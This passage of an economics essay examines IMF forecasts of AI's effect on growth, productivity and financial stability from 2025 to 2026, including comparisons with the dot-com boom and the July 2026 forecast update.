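AI has improved quickly and become far cheaper since Tavares and Acemoglu chose their assumptions. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) noted in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an IMF report on a workshop with outside experts, that the price of using some leading models had dropped by more than 99 percent. Acemoglu's 4.6 percent now looks too low, because better models can do more tasks and lower prices make a larger share of those tasks worth handing over to AI.

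Better performance on tasks AI already does matters less than an increase in the share of tasks it can do. If AI reduced labor costs in Acemoglu's 4.6 percent of tasks to zero, TFP would rise by about 2.5 percent over ten years by his method. If AI instead affected 30 percent of tasks, and the saving stayed at 27 percent, TFP would rise by more than 4 percent. Barhoumi and colleagues also concluded from growth theory that the share of tasks automated probably matters more than the gain within each one. Tasks that AI can't do, such as those requiring someone to be physically present, limit the overall gain.

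Faster progress also doesn't directly build power stations, reorganize companies or settle regulation. According to the World Bank, fewer than one in five American firms were using AI. Participants at the IMF workshop considered two futures that differed only in how quickly firms and institutions absorbed AI, which became equally capable in each by the early 2030s. They expected productivity and output to rise in both, but less in the one where regulation, skills shortages and public resistance slowed adoption. Barhoumi and colleagues concluded that policymakers could not assume a single baseline for AI.

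Faster AI progress could add most to growth by speeding up research. Tavares's three channels do not include AI accelerating scientific discovery or the development of better AI, either of which could keep productivity growing after the first round of adoption. Barhoumi and colleagues wrote that this feedback could produce anything from a limited gain to explosive growth, depending on how quickly returns to research diminish and how long it takes to test new ideas. If the feedback is strong, the gain could exceed 0.8 points a year.

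## The investment boom and the wait for productivity gains, October 2025 to 2026

By October 2025, companies were spending so much on data centers and chips that AI was affecting the IMF's forecast for the current year. Gourinchas distinguished the immediate increase in demand from this spending from the later increase in what the economy can produce as using AI raises productivity.

Extra demand pushes inflation up when workers and materials are already scarce, while higher productivity tends to hold it down.

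### Why the spending was in the forecast

Forecasters can track AI spending through company accounts, construction and trade figures, so they can include it in their baseline forecasts without deciding whether the technology will raise productivity. In January 2026 IMF staff estimated that technology spending had added about 0.3 percentage points to American growth in the first three quarters of 2025. Axios' *The global economy is still on a path to slower growth* (2025) named AI investment and lower tariffs as the main reasons growth had been slightly better than expected.

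AI investment can raise American GDP by less than the amount spent, because GDP counts only what a country produces itself. If a $10 billion data center contains $6 billion of imported chips, it adds $4 billion to American GDP, and the other $6 billion counts toward the GDP of Taiwan and other exporters. All $10 billion counts toward world GDP, because imports and exports cancel out. According to the IMF's *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026), technology spending kept growing strongly in the last quarter of 2025, but its high import share offset the effect on American GDP.

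Productivity gains are harder to forecast because they depend on how many firms adopt AI and how well they use it. In October 2025, IMF staff modeled benefits from AI "moderately larger than in the current baseline", which implies that the baseline already included some, though they didn't say how much. The upside risk at that point was therefore a bigger or faster gain than the baseline assumed.

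Whatever IMF staff had included, it did not raise their medium-term forecast much. In *A New Global Economic Landscape Slowly Takes Shape* (2025), the first chapter of the October report, they projected average growth of 3.2 percent a year for 2027–30, compared with 3.7 percent in 2000–19. Their medium-term forecast was still about 3.2 percent in April 2026, after another six months of the boom.

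### The dot-com comparison

Gourinchas compared the boom with the late 1990s, when investors put large sums into internet companies. In his October 2025 foreword for the IMF, *An Unchanged Outlook Masks Complex Forces as the Policy Landscape Shifts*, he wrote that optimism about a new technology was again raising share prices and investment, and that people whose shares had gained value were spending more. He saw two ways this could go wrong.

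If the boom continued, demand might grow faster than the economy could supply goods and workers, and central banks would have to raise interest rates. Gourinchas noted that the Federal Reserve had raised its rate by 1.75 percentage points between June 1999 and May 2000 to contain inflation. He also expected the boom to push up the neutral interest rate, the rate at which monetary policy neither stimulates nor slows the economy. If the neutral rate rises and a central bank leaves its own rate unchanged, it unintentionally stimulates the economy.

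The other danger was that companies would not earn the profits investors expected, which he said often happens with new technologies of this kind. Share prices could then fall sharply. Shareholders would feel poorer and spend less, and the losses could spread to other financial markets. He discussed both dangers under the heading "The AI surge, promise or peril?" in his blog post *Global Economic Outlook Shows Modest Change Amid Policy Shifts and Complex Forces* (2025).

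His staff used stronger language in the first chapter, writing that an AI bust could be as severe as the dot-com crash of 2000–01 because a few technology firms dominated the stock indexes and lightly regulated private lenders were financing much of the expansion. They also thought the recovery could be slow if AI had caused its own misallocation problem by drawing too much capital into a narrow group of firms.

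### AI's share of the 1 percent

In the same blog post, Gourinchas wrote that lower uncertainty, lower tariffs and AI could together raise world output by about 1 percent in the near term, "under modest assumptions". The figure comes from a box that three staff economists, Jared Bebee, Dirk Muir and Rafael Portillo, wrote for the first chapter. They added the three changes one after another to one of the IMF's models of the world economy.

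| Change | Effect on world output in the near term, percent | Effect in the long term, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Less uncertainty about trade policy | 0.4 | little or nothing |
| Return to the tariffs of January 2025 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Larger benefits from AI | 0.3 (0.4 in the foreword) | 1.4 |
| All three | about 1 | about 2 |

AI accounts for about a third of the near-term gain and two-thirds of the long-term one. Both gains are in the level of output, so the 1.4 percent is a total, not an annual gain. The three economists defined the long term as at least 50 years ahead. Even at the bottom of the range in Tavares's box, output would be about 1 percent higher after only ten years.

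The foreword and the box differ on the causes of the gain as well as its size. Gourinchas presented his 0.4 percent as the result of higher TFP, "beyond its effects on investment". But Bebee, Muir and Portillo's AI calculation assumed both extra investment in computers and software, especially in the United States and China, and a rise in world TFP of about 0.8 percent over ten years.

That rise in TFP averages only 0.08 percent a year, which is too little to explain a gain of 0.3 percent in 2026. Investment could explain it, because the three economists found that AI would raise world investment by an additional 1.5 percent over 2026–27. Investment is about a quarter of world output, so that increase is worth almost 0.4 percent of output. Most of the first-year gain therefore probably comes from demand, although firms would have little reason to invest more if they did not expect AI to make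 them more productive.

### The January 2026 estimates

Gourinchas wrote his next blog post, *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (Adrian and Gourinchas, 2026), with Tobias Adrian, the IMF's financial counselor. In the post's good case, AI would raise world output by 0.3 percent in 2026, relative to the baseline. In its bad case, a moderate fall in AI share prices and tighter financial conditions would lower output by 0.4 percent. Gourinchas repeated both figures in his opening remarks at the IMF's *Press Conference on the Release of the January 2026 World Economic Outlook* (2026).

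These numbers have no probabilities attached, and neither isolates the effect its label suggests, so they don't describe a bet with slightly more to lose than to win. The 0.3 percent figure, from October, includes a large investment component. The 0.4 percent figure, also from October, comes from a scenario in which companies' borrowing costs rose worldwide, by half a percentage point in advanced economies and China and by a full point in other emerging markets. The fall in American share prices in that scenario was "modest", and AI stocks were only part of the reason. A crash on the scale of 2000–01 would presumably do more damage, as would a fall in share prices combined with disappointing productivity, which Adrian and Gourinchas mentioned without giving a figure.

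They estimated that American shares were overvalued by only about half as much as in the dot-com years. Prices had risen less relative to earnings because many of the companies investing in AI were very profitable. During the dot-com boom, investors had often paid high prices for firms that earned little or nothing.

At the press conference, Gourinchas nevertheless gave three reasons why a correction could do broad damage. Many important AI companies are not publicly listed, so the stock market's value understates the money at stake, and their borrowing could matter too. Foreigners own more American shares than they used to, which would spread the losses abroad. The American stock market has also grown from 132 percent of annual output in 2001 to 226 percent.

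This growth nearly makes up for the smaller overvaluation. Suppose a correction would have taken 40 percent off share prices then and would take 20 percent off them now. With the market worth 132 percent of output then and 226 percent now, the first fall would have destroyed wealth equal to 53 percent of output, and the second would destroy 45 percent.

He also worried about how the companies paid for their investments. They had mainly used their own profits, but he told reporters that their plans now "vastly exceed" their cash flow, so they would have to borrow. If a data center built with borrowed money fails, the lenders may lose money along with the company, and they may then lend less to everyone else.

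Adrian and Gourinchas added that profits depend partly on how long an advanced chip stays useful. A company that buys $30 billion of chips and expects them to last six years records a cost of $5 billion a year. If better chips make them obsolete after three years, the cost is $10 billion a year. Profits are then lower than the company reported, and it needs new money for replacements three years sooner.

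Adrian and Gourinchas advised central banks to be ready to raise rates if the boom continued and to cut them quickly if it collapsed. Higher rates would hurt countries that gain little from AI, because their governments would pay more interest without collecting more tax.

### A risk in both directions

In October 2025 Gourinchas listed the AI boom among his downside risks and AI productivity among his upside risks. The two are compatible because forecasters had by then included AI spending in the baseline, so spending could fall short of the forecast. The January 2024 forecast included much less AI spending, so there was less room for a shortfall.

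"Upside risk" is still the right term for a larger or faster productivity gain than the forecast assumes, but it has become misleading as a description of Gourinchas's whole view of AI. He judged the overall balance of risks negative in both October and January, although trade conflict, public debt and threats to central banks also contributed.

Productivity can also rise while AI shares fall. In the April 2026 executive summary, IMF staff warned that investors might lower their profit expectations because of stronger competition, even if the productivity gains arrived. If several companies sell equally good AI systems and keep undercutting one another, their customers get most of the benefit. Similarly, after the dot-com crash, American productivity kept growing quickly for several years although many internet companies had failed.

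A correction could still delay the gains. Companies with less money would build fewer data centers, and some of their customers would postpone AI projects. But existing computing power would remain available, probably at lower prices. How much a correction would hurt productivity therefore depends on whether firms lack computing power or good ways to use it. Gourinchas did not address this question in these statements.

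### His last foreword

War in the Middle East dominated Gourinchas's last WEO foreword, which the IMF (2026) published in April. The fighting began on February 28 and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil. IMF staff forecast growth of 3.1 percent in 2026, assuming a short war, and said they would have forecast 3.4 percent without the war. They called the 3.1 percent figure a "reference forecast" instead of a baseline because the course of the war was so uncertain.

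Near the end, Gourinchas wrote that recent advances, especially AI agents, "raise the prospect of very meaningful productivity gains". He sounded more hopeful than in April 2024, when he had written only that AI "may" deliver strong gains, but he was no less worried. He thought financial markets "may well have run ahead of fundamentals" and warned that AI could make many jobs obsolete.

He had warned about both markets and jobs two years earlier, but here he explained how job losses could hurt growth by "potentially slowing aggregate demand". People who lose their jobs spend less, so demand could weaken just as the economy became able to produce more. He wanted governments to encourage the spread of AI and invest in skills to ease the transition.

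In a group interview reported in Lokmat Times' *AI boom yet to lift global productivity* (2026), Gourinchas said, "We don't yet see productivity gains at a macro level", although AI's technical progress had "absolutely impressed" him and his colleagues. He said AI could add 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, a lower range than the one his staff had repeated in January, and that some estimates were higher.

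He also described how overinvestment might end. Several companies were raising huge sums to compete in the same market, and there might be room for only "one or two". If the losers had borrowed, their banks would have a problem. He saw possible signs of weaker entry-level hiring. He did not expect permanent mass unemployment, but he feared that old jobs would disappear before new ones replaced them.

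### Have the gains arrived?

Some American data seem to contradict him. At the January press conference he himself spoke of "strong productivity gains" in the United States, and in April his staff described strong American activity alongside slow employment growth, which implies that output per worker was rising.

But output per worker can rise for many reasons. Workers may have more equipment, or companies may have cut their least productive jobs. Immigration had also fallen, which changed who was working and in which industries. Gourinchas's two remarks are compatible because he did not credit the January gains to AI, and his April statement was about gains that economists could trace to it.

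Programming shows how AI could be as impressive as he said and still barely change the national figures. AI is especially good at writing code, but that is only one step in making software. Someone also has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it, and these steps limit how much the final product gains from faster coding.

If writing code is a third of the work on a program and AI doubles the speed of that step, the program takes five-sixths as much work as before. The same staff can then produce 20 percent more programs.

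If software makers account for 4 percent of a country's output, total output rises by at most 0.8 percent, and by less if few people want the additional programs. Spread over several years, a gain that small is easy to miss, even though programmers' own work would have changed enormously.

A stronger objection to his assessment is that the official data might not show the gains even if they were real. Much of the delay in the data is routine, since the figures available in April 2026 mostly described 2025, when fewer firms were using AI agents, and statisticians revise their estimates for years.

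Official statistics may also mismeasure productivity while companies adopt AI. When employees spend months reorganizing a company around AI, the company pays their wages but has little extra to sell. National accounts mostly don't count this work as investment, so measured productivity is too low at first and too high later, when the reorganization raises output. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Separately, GDP largely misses the benefits of free AI services.

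These errors can hide a gain but are not evidence of one. Statisticians had trouble measuring new technologies long before generative AI, so mismeasurement can hide an acceleration only if it has recently worsened. A benefit that never appears in GDP would not make the IMF's growth forecast too low, since the IMF forecasts measured GDP.

The best reason not to read much into the absence of a gain is probably that the expected gain is small. American productivity growth often changes by more than a percentage point from one year to the next, so an AI contribution of 0.1 to 0.4 points would be nearly impossible to detect after a year or two. The April data are therefore consistent with Gourinchas's estimate, and also with no gain at all. They do count against an economy-wide effect of a point or more in 2025, unless something else was holding productivity down.

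### The July 2026 update

The IMF published its next forecast on July 8, after Gourinchas had left and before Tenreyro arrived, so neither should get credit for it. The *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) lowered the growth forecast for 2026 from 3.1 to 3.0 percent and raised the one for 2027 from 3.2 to 3.4 percent. In the *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026), IMF officials described a "V-shaped recovery".

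Staff wrote that the war was slowing growth but that faster "demand-driven momentum" in technology, thanks to advances in AI and its adoption, partly offset the slowdown. Wiseman (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, also credited booming investment in AI and other technologies. AI was now helping to offset an energy shock, mainly through companies' spending on it. The higher forecast for 2027 does not show that staff had begun to count on a productivity boom, because growth normally rebounds when a shock fades, and their forecast for the two years combined had hardly changed since April.
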